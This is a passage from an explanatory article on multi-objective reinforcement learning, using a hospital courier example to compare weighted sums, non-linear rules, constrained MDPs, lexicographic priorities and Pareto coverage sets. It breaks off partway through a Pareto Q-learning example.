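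Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi considered a group of people who each judge gambles by expected utility. He assumed that the group as a whole also judges gambles by expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the objectives correspond to the people and the policies to the gambles. Neither theorem determines what the weights should be. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and allowed every possible gamble. An agent can have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles over them.

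The theorem is consistent with the convexity result, which says that weights can reach every point on the front, because making one policy optimal is much easier than ranking all of them correctly. Under the rule that judges by the worse objective, the best available mixture of the courier policies is the even coin toss. Equal weights make this mixture optimal, though only in a tie, but they get the rest of the ranking wrong. For example, moderate (4) is better than fast (1) when judged by the worse objective, but equal weights put fast (5.5) above moderate (4.5).

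Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy. In robotics, for example, a designer usually has to settle for a good but imperfect policy, so the reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly too. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer could give 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. This would work even for the moderate courier, but a designer who could write such a reward would already know what the agent should do in every state.

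A designer may also accept a reward that only approximates the desired ranking of policies. The theorem rules out an exact match, but Skalse and Abate leave open how much a good approximation would lose.

### The dispute over whether one reward is enough

These results bear on Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. "Reward is enough" (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the related claim that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities.

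In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote the main arguments of Silver and colleagues before replying to them. One is that an agent may need many abilities to earn a simple reward in a complex environment. For example, an agent that earned 1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues also write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases.

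Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others. But they reverse the argument about generality, saying that methods for lists of rewards are more general because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also object that weighted sums can miss solutions in the dents of a Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority among objectives. The objection about dents applies only when policies cannot involve chance, as the coin toss showed. The objection about priorities is stronger, and Skalse and Abate's theorem supports it.

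The theorem concerns only rules that use average returns, so it does not settle the claim about risk, which Skalse and Abate treat separately. Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists often model such caution by applying a curve, such as a logarithm, to the outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Replacing the reward with another Markovian one therefore cannot produce such a curve. A designer may be able to produce one in an environment where many of these runs are impossible, but would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work elsewhere.

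The best defence of the reward hypothesis starts from what a consistent goal must look like. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories (records of what the agent observed and did) and over gambles between histories. They list five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
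- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** replacing B with a better option A improves any gamble between B and a third option, C.
- **Continuity:** if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

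The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee that some utility function over whole histories matches the preferences. A designer could pay out each change in utility as a reward, but calculating it might require a memory of everything that had happened. The fifth condition removes this need. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a Markovian reward r and a discount γ for each step such that:

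utility of (a step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × utility of h

The discount can vary from step to step, so this is slightly more flexible than an ordinary MDP. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Anyone who denies that one reward is enough must therefore reject at least one of the five conditions. All five look reasonable, but ordinary requests can violate them. Suppose the hospital wants the fastest courier whose average safety score is at least 4. It prefers moderate (5 for speed, 4 for safety) to fast (10 and 1), because fast breaks the limit. Mixing each evenly with cautious (1 and 10) reverses this preference. The mixture with moderate averages 3 for speed and 7 for safety, and the mixture with fast averages 5.5 for both. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the hospital prefers the one with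 fast because it is faster. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that limits of this kind do not always fit their definition of a goal.

A defender of the hypothesis can say that the hospital is inconsistent, since the chance of using the cautious policy has nothing to do with whether moderate is better than fast. A critic can answer that a limit on average harm is a sensible thing for a hospital or a regulator to ask for. The theorem does not settle who is right, but it shows exactly what they disagree about. Completeness can also be disputed. The people in Drago and colleagues' model who call two runs "incomparable" have no preference between them, which is different from being indifferent.

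### Tasks that depend on memory

A reward can fail to capture a task even when no objectives conflict. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes all of these policies optimal and no others. They prove that some tasks have no such reward. For example, suppose the courier travels back and forth between two floors, and the hospital wants it to go out by one lift and return by the other, in either order, to spread the wear. If both orders are optimal, the east lift must be a best choice in both directions. A courier that uses the east lift both ways is then also optimal, although it puts all the wear on that lift.

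Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each variation of the experiment. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than all the others and did not have to tie for first place.

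Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves a set of linear constraints requiring the acceptable policies to earn more reward than the others. However, the designer needs to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

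Bowling and colleagues reply that tasks like the lift example break their fifth condition, because the value of a choice depends on an earlier one, and that adding information to the state solves the problem. If the courier's state included the last lift it used, the designer could reward it for switching. Adding information to the state also helps with some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1, and its designer wants the total to vary as little as possible. The agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if the state includes the first reward. This reply is strong when the designer knows what the agent needs to remember, but a longer memory gives the agent more states to learn about.

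Another remedy is to use several rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a lower limit on the discounted total of each reward and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets all the limits. For the lift task, one reward could add 1 for each trip in the east lift and another could subtract 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the discounted count of east-lift trips is 10 for a courier that always uses that lift, 0 for one that never does, and about 5.3 and 4.7 for the two acceptable policies. Limits of 2 on the first reward and −8 on the second therefore accept only the two acceptable policies.

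Miura proves that this works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy. A single reward with a limit is enough only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies of states and actions as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The method can fail to exclude unwanted random policies. A courier that tosses a coin before every trip has a count of 5 and meets both limits, though it often takes the same lift twice in a row. Its frequencies are halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so any rewards and limits that excluded it would also exclude one of them.

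### Practical reasons to keep rewards separate

Even if a suitable single reward exists, someone still has to find it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that it is usually easier to specify several rewards than one that captures everything, but they report no experiment comparing the two. Booth and colleagues found that experts often get even a simple single reward wrong, but they did not test whether separate rewards would have helped.

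A courier that receives only the weighted sum cannot separate the reward for speed from the reward for safety, so if the hospital changes the weights, the courier has to learn again from new rewards. With separate rewards, it could learn policies for other weights in advance and switch immediately.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. The effect of hunger is weak evidence against a single reward, since a single reward that depends on the animal's state can also be larger for food when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop separate drives, as animals did, but they think it more practical for designers to build them in.

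Even if the hospital keeps the rewards separate, it still needs a rule for deciding when safety should take priority over speed, because the courier can take only one action at a time.

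## Non-linear rules, limits and priorities

A weighted sum trades one objective for another at a fixed rate. If avoiding one near miss is worth half a delivery per hour, it is worth that much whether the courier has a near miss every minute or almost never. A hospital might instead give up a lot of speed to make a dangerous courier acceptable, but very little to make a safe courier safer. Non-linear rules can express this preference, but they are harder to use in training because most of them don't reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP.

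### Rules without a fixed exchange rate

One option is to measure how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best available scores on all objectives. The Chebyshev distance is the largest weighted shortfall:

distance = the maximum over all objectives i of wᵢ × |zᵢ − vᵢ|

Here z is the ideal point, v is the policy's scores and w is the weights. The best courier scores are 10 for speed and 10 for safety, so the ideal point is (10, 10). Moderate falls short by 5 on speed and 6 on safety. With weights of 0.5, its distance is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Fast and cautious each fall short by 9 on one objective, so their distance is 4.5. Moderate is closest, so the rule selects it, which a weighted sum never does. The rule also selects moderate for any speed weight between 0.4 and about 0.64 (if the weights add up to 1), so the designer does not have to find one exact value.

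The ideal point is rarely known in advance. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that designers typically use the highest return seen so far on each objective, so the target moves during training. The distance also depends only on the largest shortfall. A courier scoring 6 for speed and 4 for safety would tie with moderate (5 and 4), although it dominates moderate. A smooth approximation to the maximum avoids such ties because every shortfall has some effect. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a smooth version to train agents to allocate a simulated city's resources, a problem whose Pareto front can have dents.

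The max-min rule judges a policy by its worst score:

utility = min(v₁, v₂, …, v_d)

Maximising the lowest score suits fairness problems, where each objective is the welfare of a different person or group. The scores must be in comparable units, or the lowest one means little.

A designer who finds max-min too strict can use a power mean, which lies between the minimum and the ordinary average. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, first rescale each objective to run from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success), then calculate:

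utility = ((v₁ᵖ + … + v_dᵖ) / d)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the minimum. With the courier scores divided by 10, fast scores higher than moderate at p = 1 (0.55 against 0.45), but moderate scores higher at p = −1 (0.44 against 0.18). Designers can also give an objective lower priority by raising its baseline, so the agent attends to the others first. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained without these rules often earned about 1,000 points by standing still. After 48,000 steps, agents trained with the rules averaged 2,289 points on Hopper's standard reward, against 750 without them. El Mabsout and colleagues report that their method learns quickly but ends up performing worse than rival methods.

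With thresholds, the user ranks the objectives by importance and sets a level for each one, except the last, beyond which more makes no difference. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact comparison:

1. Replace each score vᵢ, except the last, with min(vᵢ, τᵢ), where τᵢ is the threshold.
2. Compare the two policies on the most important objective. The higher score wins.
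3. If they tie, compare them on the next objective, and so on.

Suppose safety comes first, with a threshold of 4. Safety scores above 4 count as 4, so fast, moderate and cautious score 1, 4 and 4. Moderate and cautious tie, and moderate wins because it is faster. A threshold can also be relative to the best possible result. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with a request to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time.

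Under strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the agent maximises the most important objective, with no threshold, and uses the next one only to break ties.

| Rule | Fast | Moderate | Cautious | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev distance, equal weights (lower is better) | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Moderate |
| Max-min | 1 | 4 | 1 | Moderate |
| Safety up to 4, then speed | 1, then 10 | 4, then 5 | 4, then 1 | Moderate |
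| Safety strictly first, then speed | 1, then 10 | 4, then 5 | 10, then 1 | Cautious |

### Average outcomes and individual runs

When outcomes vary from run to run, a designer has to decide whether to apply the utility function to the average outcome or to each run. If G is the vector of returns from one run, E means the average over runs and u is the utility function, the two criteria are:

- scalarised expected return: SER = u(E[G])
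- expected scalarised return: ESR = E[u(G)]

For a weighted sum the two are equal, because the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. For other rules they can differ greatly, as the coin toss between fast and cautious shows. It averages 5.5 on both objectives, so its max-min utility under SER is 5.5. But if each policy produces exactly its listed scores on every run, the lower score is always 1, so the utility under ESR is 1. Moderate scores 4 under both criteria, which makes it worse than the coin toss under SER but better under ESR.

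SER suits someone who is affected by the total outcome of many runs. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues give the example of a logistics company that wants to reduce delivery times and fuel use across all its deliveries. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling and accepts an occasional long delay. ESR suits someone who experiences a single run. A patient who has severe side effects is not helped by other patients having none, and a passenger in a self-driving taxi cares about the safety of that journey rather than the fleet's average.

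The hospital may need both criteria, because its electricity bill depends on the average over all the couriers' runs, but a patient on crutches may meet only one courier.

### Limits and multipliers

People often state a requirement as a limit, such as "as fast as possible, with an average safety score of at least 4". A constrained MDP puts the problem in this form. It adds to an ordinary MDP a separate reward for each limited quantity, and a level that the expected return must reach:

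maximise average speed, subject to average safety ≥ 4

Fast breaks this limit, and cautious meets it. If the hospital uses fast with probability p and cautious otherwise, average safety is 10 − 9p and average speed is 1 + 9p. The largest p that meets the limit is two-thirds, which gives an average speed of 7 and an average safety of 4. Moderate has the same safety but a speed of only 5. The best policy here is random, and Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this is generally true in constrained MDPs. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one.

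The usual way to find the best policy is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price, the multiplier λ:

L = speed + λ × (safety − 4)

For any fixed λ this is a weighted sum, so a standard algorithm can maximise it. The three policies score:

- fast: 10 − 3λ
- moderate: 5
- cautious: 1 + 6λ

Fast has the highest score when λ is below 1, and cautious does when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 they both score 7, and so does every mixture of them, including the best one. This value of λ is also the amount of speed given up for each extra unit of safety the limit requires, so lowering the limit from 4 to 3 would raise the best average speed from 7 to 8.

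The algorithm does not know the right multiplier at the start, so it adjusts it during training:

1. Start with a multiplier, such as 0.
2. Improve the policy, using speed + λ × safety as the reward.
3. Measure the policy's average safety.
4. Change λ to λ − β × (safety − 4), where β is a step size, but never let it fall below 0.
5. Go back to step 2.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit, which rises while the agent is too dangerous and can fall once it is safe.

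This procedure may never settle. Suppose β is 0.1 and step 2 always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. At λ = 0 the best policy is fast, whose safety is 3 below the limit, so λ rises by 0.3. Fast remains the best policy until λ reaches 1.2, when cautious replaces it. Cautious has a safety score 6 above the limit, so λ drops to 0.6. Two more rounds of fast bring λ back to 1.2, and the cycle repeats forever. Fast is used in two rounds out of three, so the averages over a cycle are exactly right, at 7 for speed and 4 for safety, but no single round's policy has those scores. If the hospital stops training on a round of fast, it gets a courier with a safety score of 1.

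As Lu and colleagues explain, most of the theoretical guarantees for this type of training apply to a mixture of all the policies that training produced, not to the last one. To use the mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy and pick one at random to use, and that policy might break the limit badly.

One remedy is to make the multiplier respond sooner. The standard update adds up past violations, so it reacts late and overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added a term for the size of the current violation and another for how quickly it is changing. The three terms together are known as PID control, which engineers also use in thermostats and cruise control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe this method.

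Lu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for randomness to the reward and pull the multiplier gently towards zero. With the bonus, the courier's policy shifts gradually from fast to cautious as λ rises, instead of switching all at once, so a single random policy can meet the limit. They prove that the final policy comes as close as desired to the best speed and the required safety. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, and an extension covers some larger ones. Under this guarantee, however, halving the permitted error can require about 11 times as many updates.

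Even a perfect solution to this problem would not protect every patient. Under the best mixture, two-thirds of runs have a safety score of 1 and the rest score 10. The average is 4, as required, but the courier is dangerous on most runs. If the hospital wants a safety score of at least 4 on every run, it has to use moderate and accept a speed of 5 instead of 7. It could also limit the proportion of runs that score below 4. The wording of a limit therefore matters as much as its level, and a regulator who sets only an average may not get the protection the public expects.

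A limit can also be too rigid. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company that has contracts to deliver a fixed amount but could send most of its workers to explore a promising new site. An absolute limit would forbid any plan that breaches the contracts, although the managers might accept a breach if the potential gain were large enough. The company could instead use a utility function that subtracts the contractual penalty and the estimated damage to its reputation whenever deliveries fall short. Utility would still drop suddenly at the point of breach, but a large enough gain could outweigh the drop.

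### Putting one objective strictly first

Strict priority suits objectives that a designer would never trade off against others. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, relate it to the conditions that Bowling and colleagues used to analyse the reward hypothesis. They imagine an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. This violates continuity, because no gamble between a good outcome and the terrible one is as good as a mediocre safe outcome. If the preferences otherwise meet the standard conditions, safety takes strict priority. A person with these preferences ranks options first by the probability of staying safe and then, if two are equally safe, by expected utility when nothing goes wrong.

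A limit on an average violates independence as well as continuity, so the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to choose actions at random, and it can change with the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with strict priority, and a discount factor below 1 for each objective, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Strict priority may therefore be easier to explain to hospital staff, since the courier always does the same thing in the same situation.

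The choice of rule can change the route a robot takes. Shakerinava and colleagues consider a robot that has to reach a target on the far side of a dangerous area. If the designer adds a penalty for time spent in the area, the robot may cut through a corner of it to save time. A limit on time spent in the area can have the same result if the limit is above zero. A limit of zero, or strict priority for safety, sends the robot all the way round.

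If no completely safe route exists, a limit of zero has no solution, whereas strict priority still selects the least dangerous route. But strict priority accepts any loss of speed in return for any gain in safety, so it might rank a courier that never leaves its charger above all others. And because exact ties are rare when the scores are estimates, speed might never affect the choice. Thresholds make the rule more practical by treating every policy that is safe enough as equally safe.

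Designers can easily make mistakes when they write a priority order into a single reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no checks. Five are primary, such as whether the idea is feasible, and four are secondary. If an idea passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of checks it passes. An idea that passes all five primary checks therefore earns 5, while one that passes only three primary checks and all four secondary checks earns 7.

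Giving 5 points for each primary check and 1 for each secondary check would rank individual ideas correctly, because four secondary checks cannot make up for one primary check. But training maximises the average score. A change in writing style that makes one idea in ten fail a primary check lowers the average by 0.5 points, but training would still favour it if every idea then passed one more secondary check, which adds 1 point. This is an example of the limit that Skalse and Abate proved for single Markovian rewards.

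### When the best action depends on past rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state using the Bellman equation, which defines that value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The equation omits past rewards because they add the same amount to every option and so cannot affect which one is best. When a non-linear rule combines the objectives, however, past rewards can affect which option is best.

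Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example that can be illustrated with a hospital courier. The courier makes two deliveries, each worth 4 to the ward that receives it. The first goes at random to the east or west ward, and the courier chooses the ward for the second. The hospital judges each run by the ward that received less, so the courier should go to the ward that missed out, which gives both wards 4. But if its state does not include the first delivery, it cannot tell which ward that was. Whatever it does, it goes to the wrong ward in half of the runs and leaves the other ward with 0. Its average utility is therefore 2 instead of 4.

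The standard remedy is an augmented state, which adds the total reward received so far on each objective to the state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues point out that when rewards are discounted, the state must also include the time step. A run can reach the same total early or late, and the weight given to later rewards depends on when it does.

The agent can still choose the worse action if it stores only average returns. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested an agent with two actions, three objectives and a utility equal to twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action returned (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and its utility was 14 − 5 = 9 each time. But the agent learned the average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. It therefore preferred the other action, which always returned (8, −3, −3), for a utility of 7. They ran the experiment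 100 times for each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent ended up with the better action in only one run. The learned averages would have been right for maximising the utility of the average return (SER), but the aim here was to maximise the average utility (ESR).

Unlike an agent trained on a single reward, an agent with an augmented state also needs the reward after training ends, because it has to keep track of what it has received. Vamplew and Foale say earlier research had overlooked this. It is no problem in a video game, but it is harder with robots, since engineers often measure rewards in the laboratory with thermal cameras, motion capture or other equipment that will not be available elsewhere. Even if the equipment is available, it may fail.

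The agent can instead use a model that predicts its rewards, but a model that predicts averages may not be good enough. In the example with the two wards, it would predict (2, 2) for the first delivery. This outcome never happens, and the agent cannot tell from it which ward missed out, so the average utility would fall back to 2. Suppose the courier could also choose, at the start, a plan that always gives each ward 3. With real rewards it should ignore this plan, since it can get 4, but with predicted rewards the plan is its best option. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who expect to have no reward signal after deployment to train the agent on the predicted rewards from the beginning, so that it can learn to choose the plan worth 3. They support this advice with small worked examples and do not report how much performance real robots would lose.

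### Thresholds when outcomes are uncertain

SER is harder still, because the best action can depend on what happens in other runs. Ding and colleagues studied this with a small task called Space Traders. An agent carries a shipment from planet A to planet B, then returns with the payment. For each leg it can choose a direct route, an indirect route or teleportation, which differ in speed and risk. It should finish as quickly as possible while keeping at least an 88% chance of success. The best policy is to take the direct route out and the indirect route back.

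Ding and colleagues trained a multi-objective version of Q-learning, a standard value-based algorithm, and gave it a memory of expected past rewards. It found the best policy in only 1 of 20 runs, because every agent that reaches planet B has survived the first leg, and its memory doesn't show how risky that leg was. Considered alone, the direct route back is safe enough, so the agent takes it. Direct routes on both legs would be too risky, so the agent has to take the indirect route out. This combination meets the 88% threshold but takes longer than the best policy.

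Random variation made the results worse. With a constant learning rate, the agent kept changing its mind, and it sometimes settled on a policy that did not meet the threshold. When the learning rate fell gradually to zero, training became stable, but all 20 runs settled on the slower policy. Ding and colleagues then tried three repairs, each with a falling learning rate:

- **A reward of −1 for every failure.** The agent could now tell how risky the first leg had been, and all 20 runs found the best policy. The repair stopped working when Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state that delayed the failure until after the agent's next move.
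- **Statistics from other runs.** The agent estimated how often it reached each state and what happened when it did not. This worked in all 20 runs of the original task, but failed when the time costs of the two legs were swapped. The statistics included exploratory actions, so they did not describe the policy the agent would finally use.
- **Choosing a whole policy at the start.** This found the best policy in all but one run across every version of the task. But the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Space Traders has only nine, while a task with 3 actions and 20 states has about 3.5 billion.

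The task has only two decisions, and Ding and colleagues tested only one kind of utility function. Still, a method that fails on such a small task is unlikely to be reliable on tasks with thousands of decisions.

Thresholds also magnify errors in the estimated scores. Suppose a new courier scores 9 for speed and 3.9 for safety. If the agent overestimates its safety by 0.1, this courier appears to meet the threshold of 4 and replaces moderate. A weighted sum would limit the loss to about the size of the error. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues measured this effect on a treasure-hunting task with ten policies on the Pareto front, adding the same overestimate to every score. This never changed the choice under a weighted sum, since every policy gained equally. With thresholds, even small overestimates caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong. Chebyshev distance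 led to some wrong choices, but fewer than thresholds did.

Ding and colleagues suggest using policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy to improve its overall result and so do not have to judge each action separately. Tercan and Prabhu developed one for objectives with thresholds. Each update improves the most important objective still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid harming the more important ones. *LPPG-RL* (2025) follows a similar approach. It argues against computing the whole Pareto front and then searching it for the policy with the right priorities, because the front would have to be very detailed and the computation grows quickly with the number of objectives.

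Tercan and Prabhu also describe a way to reuse methods for constrained MDPs. The designer first checks whether any policy can meet the most important threshold, then adds the next threshold, and continues until no policy can meet them all. This requires solving at most one constrained problem per objective.

### Learning a max-min policy

The max-min rule is easier to optimise under SER because it can be restated using weighted sums. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows that the highest achievable worst average equals the smallest value the best weighted sum can take across all weights that add up to 1. For the courier, the best weighted sum is smallest when speed and safety have equal weights. Fast and cautious then tie at 5.5, which is also the max-min utility of the coin toss.

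Finding the weights is not enough, because a standard algorithm may still choose either of the tied policies. Park and colleagues therefore add a bonus for randomness, as Lu and colleagues do for constrained MDPs. In a small example where two actions tie, the policy approaches an even split between them as the bonus shrinks.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first holds the weights fixed and improves the policy for the weighted sum. The second tries small random changes to the weights, estimates which direction lowers the value of the weighted sum, and moves the weights that way. This tends to give more weight to objectives that are doing badly. Since each policy update uses an ordinary weighted sum, the agent needs no memory of past rewards.

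Park and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated junction with more traffic from the north and south than from the east and west. Each direction had its own reward, which fell as its cars waited longer. The worst-off direction had an average return of −1,455 with the algorithm, compared with −2,397 with an agent trained on equal weights. Equal weights served the four directions unequally because the busier roads needed more weight. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west.

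A third agent, trained to maximise the average of each run's worst return, reached −1,837. It was trained for ESR, while the comparison measured SER, so part of the gap may come from the difference in criterion. The junction results are also averages, so a controller that favours different roads on different days could score well even if, each day, drivers on one of the roads have a terrible journey.

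## Computing a set of trade-offs and choosing from it

A weighted sum, a non-linear rule or a limit has to be set before training starts. A hospital that can't yet say how much speed it would give up for safety can instead train several couriers with different trade-offs, compare how they perform, and then choose one.

### When to postpone the choice

Sometimes the weights are not known until after planning. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) describe a public transport operator that wants to cut both travel times and pollution, and pays for its pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Replanning the whole network every morning may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of plans in advance that includes a best plan for each possible price, then choose from the set when it learns the price.

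At other times nobody can state the weights. A new railway line may spoil a beautiful view, and committee members may disagree about what the view is worth, but they can still compare finished plans. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing from real alternatives, which is why decision analysts usually present the alternatives first.

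A set of policies takes more computation than a single policy. If the hospital knows its weights and doesn't expect them to change, it has little reason to compute more than one.

### Which policies the set needs

A coverage set contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. Its size depends on what the designer knows about the user. If the utility function is a weighted sum with unknown weights, the designer needs only a convex coverage set, which for the courier consists of the fast policy (10 for speed, 1 for safety) and the cautious one (1 and 10). The moderate policy (5 and 4) is not the best under any weights. If the designer knows only that higher scores are never worse, the set may have to cover the whole Pareto front, including the moderate policy.

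| What the designer knows | Deterministic policies only | Random policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Utility is a weighted sum | Fast, cautious | Fast, cautious |
| Utility rises with every objective | Fast, moderate, cautious | Fast, cautious and mixtures of them |

The last cell holds because the set of average outcomes is convex when policies can involve chance. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is needed only when the utility function may be non-linear and the policies must be deterministic. Their analysis applies the utility function to average returns (SER), so a hospital that cares about each run separately may still want moderate.

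Deterministic policies can also improve if they keep track of time. Suppose that at every step a courier can earn 3 for the east ward, 3 for the west ward, or 1 for each. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing 1 for each returns 10 per ward. Alternating between the wards returns 15.8 for the one served first and 14.2 for the other. A search limited to policies that depend only on the current state would miss this better policy.

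Earlier research mostly assumed that the goal was to compute the Pareto front, which Hayes and colleagues call the axiomatic approach. They recommend a utility-based approach, in which the designer collects what is known about the user, decides whether random policies are acceptable, and only then works out which set to compute. The front is often far larger than the set the user needs, so an algorithm can spend most of its computation on policies the user would never choose.

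### Measuring the quality of a set

Researchers most often compare sets of policies by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives this region is an area. For the courier, with a reference point of zero on both objectives, cautious covers a strip 1 wide and 10 high, moderate adds a strip 4 wide and 4 high, and fast adds one 5 wide and 1 high:

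hypervolume = 1 × 10 + 4 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 31

Without moderate, the hypervolume is 1 × 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. Adding moderate raises it by 63%, but a hospital whose utility is a weighted sum gains nothing from it.

The choice of reference point can also make a missing option hard to notice. If the reference value for safety is −40 instead of zero, the hypervolume is 431 with the moderate option and 419 without it. The moderate option still adds 12, but a set that lacks it now reaches 97% of the full score.

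Hayes and colleagues prefer measures based on what users would gain. Expected utility takes the best policy in the set for each possible user and averages the resulting utilities. If the weight on speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the courier set has an expected utility of 7.75 with or without moderate. Maximum utility loss is the most that any user could lose by choosing from this set instead of the full front. Without moderate, a hospital that judges deterministic couriers by their worse score would drop from a utility of 4 to 1, a loss of 3. Unlike hypervolume, both measures need an assumption about who the users might be.

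How much policies appear to improve depends on the measure used. When Hayes and colleagues trained policies to run a simulated dam, one round of training nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

### Repeating the training with different weights

The simplest way to build a set is to choose a list of weights, train one policy for each, and discard any policy that another dominates. Every run can use a standard algorithm, but many runs may produce the same policy. In the dam example, Hayes and colleagues trained 30 policies with randomly chosen weights, and most had almost identical scores for flooding and water supply.

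A designer can save runs by choosing each weight in the light of earlier results, as in a method called optimistic linear support. For the courier it would work like this:

1. Train for speed alone and for safety alone, which gives fast and cautious.
2. Find the weight at which they tie. This is 0.5, where both score 5.5.
3. Train at that weight. If no policy scores above 5.5, the convex coverage set is complete.
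4. If a better policy appears, find the weights at which it ties with its neighbours, and repeat the test there.

A courier scoring 7 on both objectives would appear at step 3, and the next weights to test would be one-third and two-thirds. The stopping rule is reliable only if each run finds the best policy for its weights, which rarely happens when training on complex tasks.

### Storing many outcomes at once

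Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé introduced in 2014, finds many policies in one run. For each action in each state, ordinary Q-learning stores one number, which estimates the return if the agent takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. Pareto Q-learning instead stores a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile trade-off that remains possible after the action.

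Suppose turning left at a junction earns the courier 1 for speed and 0 for safety. From the next corridor it can achieve (4, 1), (2, 3) or (1, 2), and the discount factor is 0.9. The update has three steps:

1. Remove dominated vectors. (2, 3) dominates (1, 2), which leaves (4, 1) and (2, 3).
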